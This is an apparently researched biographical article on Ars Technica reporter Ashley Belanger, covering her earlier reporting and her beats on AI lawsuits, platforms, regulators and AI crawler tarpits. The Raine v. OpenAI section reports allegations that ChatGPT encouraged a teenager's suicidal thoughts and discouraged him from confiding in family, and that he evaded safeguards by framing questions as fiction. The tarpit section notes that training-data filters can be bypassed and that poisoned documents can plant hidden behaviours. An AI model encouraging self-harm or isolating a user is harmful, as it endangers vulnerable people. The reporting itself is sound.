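# Ashley Belanger: career and technology policy reporting at Ars Technica

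## Education, early journalism and the move to Ars Technica

Ashley Belanger is a senior policy reporter at Ars Technica, a technology and science news site owned by the magazine publisher Condé Nast. She covers courts, regulators and technology platforms, including lawsuits over AI. Before that, she wrote arts criticism, worked at a local newspaper and earned a master's degree in science writing. This account draws on biographies, one of her earlier articles and other publications, not on her articles for Ars Technica.

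### From arts criticism to science writing

Belanger earned a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Florida. *Ashley Belanger*, an undated profile from MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing, where she later studied, lists two jobs without dates: associate editor of Orlando Weekly, a local paper in Florida, and culture writer for MeTV, a national network that shows classic television. She was also an arts critic interested in neuroscience and technology, and wrote essays that discussed scientific theories in the context of pop music. According to the profile, these essays won her recognition, but it names no prize or publication.

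Her freelance work moved closer to public policy. According to MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing, she tried to connect public health studies to social issues, and wrote long web features for Teen Vogue on child marriage and school shootings. Teen Vogue, another Condé Nast title, had by then expanded from fashion into politics and current affairs. In September 2017 it ran "Wedlocked", a series on child marriage in the United States and the laws that permit it. The Tahirih Justice Center (2017), which campaigns against child marriage and advised the magazine on the series, reposted an extract in which one of its staff argues that consent rules are mostly about parents' control and do little to protect children's welfare. The center does not name the writer, so it is unclear whether the series included Belanger's feature.

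She then enrolled at MIT. The MIT Graduate Program in Science Writing's *Ashley Belanger* lists her in the class of 2020, with general sciences, neuroscience and public health as her fields. While at MIT, she worked as a research assistant for the science magazine Undark, for Gastropod, a podcast about the science and history of food, and for MIT's School of Engineering.

Her master's thesis, *Where the Desert Ghost Roams*, is about the Sonoran pronghorn, an endangered animal that can run up to 60 miles per hour. About 200 remain in the United States, all in a shrinking patch of desert in southwest Arizona. According to MIT's summary, Belanger follows the team trying to keep them alive, which carries food and water to the herd when the desert is too dry for grazing. The team's two main problems are drought and the US Border Patrol, whose agents drive off-road through the pronghorn's range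 as they monitor migrants. The driving worsens the effects of the drought by drying out plants and diverting the flow of water. According to the summary, the pronghorn has a nearly one in four chance of going extinct by the end of the century.

That second problem makes the thesis about government as well as wildlife, since one public agency's work degrades the habitat of a species that others are spending heavily to save. A library record of *Where the desert ghost roams* (2021) dates the thesis to 2020 and its publication by MIT to 2021. The record also lists the science writer Thomas Levenson under "other authors", probably because he supervised the thesis.

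### Reporting on Massachusetts group homes

During her studies, Belanger interned at the investigative unit of GBH, the public broadcaster in Boston. GBH News describes the unit's method as "original sourcing, data and documents", and one article from her internship, *Disability advocates decry change in state COVID reports on group homes*, uses all three. GBH News published the article, which covers a change to a table of figures, on June 24, 2020.

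In May of that year, Massachusetts began publishing a weekly dashboard of cumulative COVID-19 cases and deaths among residents of group homes for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. In mid-June, the state replaced these totals with current cases and deaths from the past week. Old reports stayed online, but anyone who wanted an up-to-date total had to request it from the Department of Developmental Services, which oversees the homes. Meanwhile, the state had been adding detail to its daily reports on nursing homes.

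Belanger used the Hogan Regional Center in Hathorne to show the effect. The new report listed no current infections, no deaths in the past week and 50 recoveries. Earlier reports had listed 55 cases and five deaths. The 50 recoveries and five deaths account for all 55 cases, so the new report had, in effect, left out the deaths. The department's statewide count on June 19 was 1,581 resident cases and 99 resident deaths.

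The state's figures on staff had a larger gap. Visits had stopped in March, so healthcare workers and support staff were the only people going in and out. The state counted staff infections only in the homes it ran, where it had recorded 1,817 cases and five deaths. It published no staff totals for private homes, where 90% of residents lived. Belanger put the number of residents in both kinds of home at about 9,000, so the state's staff count covered homes that housed roughly 900 people.

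The rules for staff were loose too. Workers did not have to take a test, could work at several facilities, and could look after infected and uninfected residents in the same shift. The department checked them for symptoms at the door and required masks. The Disability Law Center, an advocacy group, had given the department photographs of some staff helping residents without masks, and of one with her mask pulled down in the same room as a resident. The photographs are good evidence that some workers broke the mask rule, but there are too few to show how many did.

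Belanger also examined why nursing homes had stricter standards. The state said nursing homes had to test 90% of their staff to qualify for certain state funding, while funding for group homes had no such condition. The department had tested more than 12,300 group home workers and 6,900 residents through a mobile service since April 10, but staff could decline. Rick Glassman, the Disability Law Center's director of advocacy, told her that officials had ruled out mandatory tests at a meeting the week before. They had agreed to consider ways of getting more staff to wear protective equipment. Glassman and other advocates wanted random spot checks and penalties.

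Belanger included a reply from the department's ombudsman, Christopher Klaskin, who said that safety was the department's top priority, that anyone in its residential system could request a test, and that people with complaints could take them to a separate state commission. But Belanger also included an interview with Donna Jay, a regional officer of a group run by people with disabilities, who said that residents feared retaliation if they complained.

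Jay also objected that residents had to wear masks and take tests while staff, who were infected at higher rates, did not. The article's figures show more infections among staff than residents in the state-run homes, but Belanger does not give the number of staff, so the rates cannot be compared. One mother suspected that a worker had brought the virus into her son's house, but the private company that ran the home never identified the source. The clearest reason the change of format was worth a news story is that another mother had been using the state's numbers to decide when her son could safely return to his group home.

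*Ashley Belanger*, a biography from Knight Science Journalism @MIT, a fellowship programme for science journalists, lists other subjects she covered in these years. She reported on policy decisions about gun control, nursing homes and prisons, as well as child marriage and group homes, for outlets including Teen Vogue, GBH News and The Boston Globe. The National Geographic Society paid for her reporting on conditions at domestic violence centers in Florida during the pandemic. She held one of the programme's project fellowships in 2020–21. The biography calls her an investigative science journalist "whose reporting tracks how science informs social policy". This description fits her group homes article reasonably well, although the science in that article mostly concerns who was collecting which data.

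### Arrival at Ars Technica

The date Belanger joined Ars Technica is uncertain. The Knight biography, which is undated, still describes her as a freelancer in Chicago and does not mention the site. The MIT Graduate Program in Science Writing says she held the fellowship before Ars Technica, and her first entry in a headline index is from July 2022. She therefore probably joined between the 2020–21 fellowship and the summer of 2022. The index may omit earlier articles, however, and she may have joined before publishing any.

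Her title has changed at least once. The MIT Graduate Program in Science Writing lists her as a "senior technology reporter covering innovation", but her current title is senior policy reporter. The page is undated, so it does not show when her title changed or whether her beat changed too.

Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded Ars Technica in 1998 as a site for computer enthusiasts, with news and guides about hardware and software. It now also covers science, video games, technology policy and politics. In its early years, most of its news was short commentary on other sites' stories. Condé Nast bought it in May 2008 in a $25 million purchase that included two other websites. Afterwards, its writers began doing more of their own interviews and investigations. Advertising pays for most of the operation, and subscriptions provide some income.

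In August 2024 Condé Nast, the parent company of Ars Technica, signed a multi-year content agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The two companies have not disclosed the terms. Belanger's coverage includes OpenAI, so her employer's parent company does business with a subject of her reporting, but this is not evidence that the agreement has affected her work.

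## Reporting on AI lawsuits

Belanger's earliest confirmed report on an AI lawsuit is *Getty sues Stability AI for copying 12M photos and imitating famous watermark*, which Ars Technica published on February 6, 2023. It came about seven months after her first article listed in a headline index and less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She may have written about AI before then.

Search listings credit Belanger with reports in 2025 and January 2026 on a dispute over ChatGPT users' conversations, but those credits lack independent confirmation. It is also unclear whether she covered Anthropic's dispute with book authors or the Raine family's suit against OpenAI, although both fall within her beat.

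### Image generators and a shared subject

Getty Images licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers. Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. Getty sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 for training the program on its photographs without a licence, and filed a second suit in a US federal court in Delaware in February. The US suit includes a trademark claim because Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with a version of Getty's watermark.

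The watermark helps Getty in two ways. A program would be unlikely to draw it without training on many marked photographs, so it is good evidence of copying. It could also lead a viewer to think that Getty supplied the picture, which is a trademark problem whether or not the training was legal. But evidence of copying does not decide the copyright claim, because in the US Stability AI could admit that it copied the photographs and still argue fair use, which allows some use of copyrighted work without permission.

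Two other Ars Technica writers covered the suits over Stable Diffusion in the same few months. On January 16, Benj Edwards reported on a class action by three artists against Stability AI and two other companies, and on April 3, Timothy B. Lee wrote about what the suits could mean for the whole industry. Later accounts cite Edwards's report as a source on technical errors in the artists' complaint. The artists called Stable Diffusion a "complex collage tool" and claimed it could reproduce any image it was trained on. Researchers have extracted near copies of only about 0.03% of its training images.

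On his website, Edwards describes himself as Ars Technica's senior AI reporter from 2022 to 2026 and says he originated the AI beat there. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, gave him the same title when announcing a live event with him in November 2024. Jon Brodkin also covered AI litigation, reporting in December 2024 on Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Musk lost that case in May 2026 because he had sued too late. At least four writers could therefore cover an AI lawsuit, and Belanger's share of the total is unknown.

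### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on December 27, 2023. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal essay on AI and copying, explains that the newspaper alleged OpenAI's models had "memorized" large numbers of its articles. When prompted with the opening of an article, from one sentence to several paragraphs, ChatGPT would continue it for hundreds of words with only a few scattered changes. In March 2025 a judge let the main copyright claims go forward and dismissed a claim of unfair competition. Other plaintiffs have since joined, and the law firm Jones Walker counts 16 copyright suits in the combined case, including those of the Chicago Tribune and many authors.

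The Times produced its examples by pasting in the start of an article to get the rest, which few people do, so the examples didn't show how often ordinary users receive the newspaper's text from ChatGPT. That frequency matters because one of the four factors in a fair use ruling is harm to the market for the original work. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT does not replace the newspaper if users hardly ever receive its text, but the Times has a much stronger case if they often do. The best evidence is in the logs of users' conversations, which only OpenAI held.

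OpenAI did not keep all ChatGPT conversations, because users could delete them or mark them as temporary. Willison writes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the company had previously kept temporary chats for 30 days. It did the same with output sent to customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. His post links to an Ars Technica report on the dispute but does not name its writer.

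On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, ordered OpenAI to preserve every output log that it would have deleted, and to store these logs separately, until the court ruled otherwise. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang described the material as "the output log data that OpenAI has been destroying".

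Wang based her reasoning on how much was being deleted. At a conference in January, the discussion had centred on the many billions of conversations that OpenAI kept. The news organizations then wrote to the court to argue that the deleted conversations mattered too, and Wang concluded from their letter that the volume of deletions was significant. OpenAI had told her that it had not retained a "fraction" of conversations on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, but a fraction of many billions can still be very large. Deleted chats might also differ from the rest, and nobody could check once they were gone.

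OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with privacy laws around the world. The company said the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, as well as API customers without a "zero data retention" agreement. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and suggested an "AI privilege". No such privilege existed yet, so the proposal could not help OpenAI in front of Wang.

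Willison called the order very worrying and expected some API customers to move to providers that could still promise deletion. He also thought OpenAI's resistance was evidence against the common belief that it trains on all user data regardless of its promises. That evidence is weak, because a company might fight such an order only to protect its reputation or limit its costs.

At least one user, named Hunt, also went to court, calling the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program" in a filing. According to TechRadar's *New judge’s ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT*, Wang rejected that description in a footnote because a private company would hold the data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit, and courts are not a law enforcement agency. This answers the charge of surveillance, but not the simpler complaint that people who had deleted a conversation had good reason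 to think it was gone.

The continuing duty lasted nearly five months. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reports that Wang ended it in an order of October 9, 2025, with two exceptions. OpenAI had to keep data related to any ChatGPT accounts the Times had flagged. Logs the company had already saved would also remain accessible, so the order changed little for someone who had deleted a chat in July.

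Meanwhile, the parties were fighting over how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. The news organizations first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. Jones Walker puts the offer at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, but the firm also gives the total as tens of billions, so the share must be 0.2% or less. According to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), another law firm's briefing, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024. It therefore contains no conversations that began while the preservation order was in force.

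OpenAI then resisted producing even the full sample of 20 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) explains that the newspapers wanted to see how people use ChatGPT to create the outputs the newspapers object to. On November 7 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. She found that the company had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since it would remove identifying details and a protective order restricted use of the material. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), a paper on AI and academic publishing, reports that she refused to let OpenAI filter the logs first because conversations that do not reproduce the plaintiffs' work may still help OpenAI argue fair use. Her reasoning is sound, because logs containing only copied articles could not show how rare copying is.

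Wang refused to reconsider in December, as OpenAI had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Matthew Sag, a professor of AI law at Emory University, calls the company's stance "a reasonable public relations reaction" but not a reasonable legal one. His criticism seems right about the November dispute, which concerned anonymized logs in a quantity that OpenAI itself had proposed. It is less fair to the company's objection in May to an order covering deleted chats from all its ordinary users.

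OpenAI had seven days to deliver the logs after removing anything that could identify users. Charlotte Tobitt, of the trade publication Press Gazette, reported that the publishers' lawyers could then search them for responses that reproduced the publishers' work in whole or in part. Robert (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* that a federal judge again ruled in January 2026 that OpenAI had to turn the logs over. Search listings credit Belanger with coverage extending to that month. Whitford (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes ‘false narrative’ aimed at expanded ChatGPT discovery in US* that by late February the plaintiffs wanted access to more logs and OpenAI was accusing them of inventing a last-minute story to get it.

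### The ruling on Anthropic's books

While the parties in New York argued over evidence, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled on fair use. In August 2024, three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. They accused it of training its models on pirated copies of their books.

On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the authors' books was fair use because the company had used them to build something very different from the originals. He ruled that scanning print books it had bought was also fair use. He found that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and he sent that part of the case to trial.

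The authors in the Anthropic case had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. The Times makes that kind of claim about ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot rely on the Anthropic ruling for its whole defence, which is another reason the logs matter.

Anthropic had won on the question of training but still faced a trial that could have led to very large damages. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the class action covered hundreds of thousands of books. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, the largest copyright settlement in US history. Alsup at first declined to approve the deal, but the court gave final approval in July 2026, despite objections from some authors that the amount was too small.

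Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion to settle claims about piracy, not for the right to train an AI on books. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that had bought and scanned one copy of each book could have trained on them without paying the authors anything more.

Alsup's decision was an important early ruling, but it did not settle the law, and other judges have been less favourable to AI companies. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same federal district found for Meta in a similar case but warned that fair use might not protect other companies. In November 2025 a German court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, the court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by training ChatGPT on song lyrics and by reproducing them in its answers. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a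 US federal appeals court, held that training an AI on copyrighted material was not fair use in the case before it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Chat logs are also central evidence in Matthew and Maria Raine's suit against OpenAI and Altman. The Raines sued in a California state court on August 26, 2025, over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April, and included his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged, and that it did nothing when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

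OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction, and that he broke its terms of use. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

That last figure shows that ChatGPT urged him to seek help, but also that it repeatedly responded to signs of danger while the conversations continued, so it helps OpenAI less than it may seem to. Much of the case may depend on whether a company that can detect such a risk has a duty to do more than refer the user elsewhere.

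On the day of the suit, OpenAI promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and to strengthen protections for children. According to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide*, the company also said that it did not refer conversations about self-harm to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT use. OpenAI had made a similar privacy argument against the Times, but it concerned people who were not involved in that case.

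Ars Technica's confirmed coverage of chatbot harm includes a May 2026 report by Brodkin on a lawsuit against Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Pennsylvania officials accuse the company of presenting some of these characters as licensed medical professionals. In January, Character.AI and Google had settled a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide, along with related cases. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing potential legal liabilities among its reasons.

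## Reporting on platforms, regulators and the chip industry

Belanger also covers subjects other than AI lawsuits. A headline index links her to coverage of the sentencing of a member of the online network 764 in November 2024, the US government's purchase of a stake in Intel in August 2025, and the European Union's fine on X in December 2025. In January 2025 she reported on software that traps AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Crawlers are free to ignore the text file that websites use to restrict them.

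### The 764 sentencing

Members of 764 befriend children online, often on the chat service Discord, and blackmail them into making sexual images or hurting themselves. On November 7, 2024, a federal court in Michigan sentenced one member, 47-year-old army veteran Richard Densmore, to 30 years in prison for sexually exploiting a child. Densmore had pleaded guilty that summer, and the sentence was the maximum for a first conviction under the law prosecutors used.

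The US Justice Department calls 764 a terror network because some members hope to make society collapse. But it won Densmore's conviction for child exploitation, which required prosecutors to prove what he had done to a child, regardless of his beliefs.

No platform was a defendant. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it, and another law, Section 230, protects them from most lawsuits over what users post. Discord said that in 2023 it removed 34,000 accounts linked to 764, which suggests that the company was looking for members but also that they could easily open new accounts.

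### The government's stake in Intel

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to subsidize chip factories in the United States, and Intel won billions of dollars in grants. On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later. On August 22 Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each.

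The government paid $8.9 billion for its shares in Intel. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants it had awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips. This was public money that the government had already promised Intel without asking for shares in return, though Trump said the United States had paid nothing for them. In exchange for the shares, Intel received the money sooner and with fewer conditions.

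The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% of the company if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business fell below 51%, which gives Intel a reason not to sell its factories. These terms gave the government little formal control, but in practice it was now one of Intel's largest shareholders, led by a president who had just told Tan to resign.

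The deal split politicians in unusual ways. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, supported it because he thought taxpayers should share in profits that their subsidies made possible. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called it a step toward socialism. The deal also raised a legal question, since the CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but does not expressly allow buying shares. Intel warned investors that the deal could lead to lawsuits and hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76% of its revenue. The sale still went ahead within days.

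### The European Union's fine on X

The European Union has more formal power over X, Elon Musk's social network, than the US government took over Intel. Its Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms, with the strictest for the largest, and lets the European Commission fine companies that break them. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on December 5, 2025, the first fine under the act.

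The Commission found three breaches. One concerned the blue checkmark, which once marked accounts that X had verified. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that any user could now buy one without X checking their identity. The Commission ruled that this was deceptive and exposed people to fraud. The other two limited what outsiders could learn about X. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the company's public archive of advertisements was unreliable and incomplete, and that its terms of service barred researchers from automatically collecting public posts.

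X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026. It complained of "grave procedural errors" and "a tortured interpretation" of its duties in a statement quoted by the security company Bitdefender. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases, one from X's companies, one from X.AI Holdings and one from Musk.

X also began to comply while it appealed. It changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). It promised a better advertising archive, faster screening of researchers' applications, free access to data and an end to the ban on scraping by eligible researchers. The Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, so the deadline falls in January 2027.

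EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators and advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of its weak audit measures. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account. The weak audit measures are a real problem because without a good audit, the Commission would have to rely largely on X's account of its own progress.

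The case has also become a dispute between governments. Trump called the fine censorship, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Crofts (2026), in *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*, reported on August 27 that the US government had asked the court for permission to support X. The Justice Department announced its request on September 24. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research asked to support the Commission, because X's breaches had kept researchers from using public data.

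Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote an official who said the Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". This argument may help Musk and the American parent companies, but it is weak for X's Irish subsidiary, which provides the service in Europe. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens.

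The charge of censorship does not fit this fine well either, because X could have met all three duties without deleting any posts. The charge is more relevant to the rest of the Commission's investigation, which covers illegal content and manipulated information on X and was still open in July 2026.

### AI crawlers and Nepenthes

Many website owners want AI companies to stop scraping their sites. They usually try to do this with robots.txt, a small text file that gives instructions to crawlers. An owner can name a crawler, list the pages it may or may not visit, and set a minimum wait between downloads. For example, an owner might let Google's crawler read everything but ask all others to stay out of one folder.

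Developers proposed the system in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, formally adopted it in 2022. It has no legal force of its own. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, call it "honor-based" because nothing in the system forces crawlers to follow the file, though well-behaved ones do.

Site owners complain that AI crawlers are hard to exclude. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, AI companies use many crawlers and often rename them, so owners have to keep updating their robots.txt files. Some companies ignore the file or find ways around it. Owners also complain about the amount of traffic. Anthropic's crawler visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day, and OpenAI's visited a site of billions of linked junk pages more than three million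 times in a day.

In January 2025, a programmer who goes by Aaron B responded to stories like these by releasing Nepenthes, a "tarpit" program named after a carnivorous plant. It slowly serves crawlers pages filled with random links, all of which lead to more pages of the same kind. A simple crawler follows every link it finds, so it can continue indefinitely without reaching anything useful.

Aaron B said a site owner can use the program to hide real pages among a flood of false ones, or set it up as a trap purely to waste AI companies' computing power. Aaron B told 404 Media that the program was also partly an artwork and an expression of rage at how the internet was changing.

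Someone who claimed to run an AI company said on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that such traps were easy to avoid. Aaron B replied that crawlers, including Google's, had left millions of lines in the program's access logs. The logs are good evidence that crawlers entered the maze, but not that the visits cost the crawlers' owners much, since a large crawler downloads from many sites at once. Aaron B acknowledged this but said the crawlers were still wasting resources.

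The United Nations University warns that tarpits use their operators' server capacity and energy, and that they may trap search engines' crawlers, which would make a site harder to find. It also mentions reports that OpenAI's crawler had escaped from Nepenthes. Blocking AI crawlers is a less drastic option, which more than a million customers of the internet services company Cloudflare had chosen by July 2025.

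Tarpit pages can end up in training data, though there is little sign that they have done harm there. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for output from two tarpits and a service that serves deliberately false text and code. They found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. Only one page from the Nepenthes tarpit had reached FineWeb, a large dataset prepared for training, and one page is very unlikely to affect a model trained on it.

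The same study also found that the filters that protect training data are easy to get past. Standard filters kept only 16.4% of tarpit output, but they kept 91.9% when Zhang and colleagues added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The filters apparently checked the form of the text much more than its meaning. Earlier research found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, but researchers had designed those documents for that purpose, whereas Nepenthes mostly wastes a crawler's time.

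### Use of Belanger's report by researchers

Belanger wrote about these tools in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers that ignore robots.txt*. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) cites the article under her name, published by Ars Technica in January 2025. 404 Media's report on Nepenthes came out on January 23, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. The exact day of Belanger's article is uncertain, so there is no good basis for saying that she broke the story. Programmers were already discussing Nepenthes on Hacker News when 404 Media covered it.

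Kim and colleagues at Duke University cite Belanger's article as background for the points that heavy scraping can make websites unstable, that site owners are trying to stop it, that some crawlers ignore robots.txt, and that a tarpit is one possible defence. They describe the existing evidence that crawlers ignore robots.txt as anecdotal. This is a reasonable use of her reporting, since journalism of this kind can show that a problem exists but usually cannot measure how common it is.

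The phrase "AI haters" in the headline describes the people who build tarpits and does not show what Belanger thinks of them. No interview giving her own view of AI has turned up, and neither has any published criticism of her reporting. Her choice of stories is poor evidence of her opinions, because a policy reporter would have reason to cover crawlers whatever she thought of AI's risks.

The Duke team then tested the claim that crawlers disobey robots.txt by posting three versions of the file on one busy university site for two weeks each. The team first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then put parts of the site off limits, and finally told nearly all crawlers to stay out. Overall, compliance fell as the rules became stricter.

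Under the near-total ban, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied every time, while Apple's Applebot complied about 4% of the time and Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, about 3%. GPTBot complied only about 31% of the time when robots.txt closed off just part of the site. An earlier test by Liu and colleagues found that six of seven AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised, while Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, did not.

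The headline's description of scrapers "that ignore robots.txt" is therefore accurate for some AI crawlers but not others. These figures are approximate because a crawler can use a false name, so some of the violations may come from impostors. The university already blocked some suspected impostors before they reached its sites. Many crawlers also checked robots.txt rarely or never, so rule changes may take a long time to affect them.
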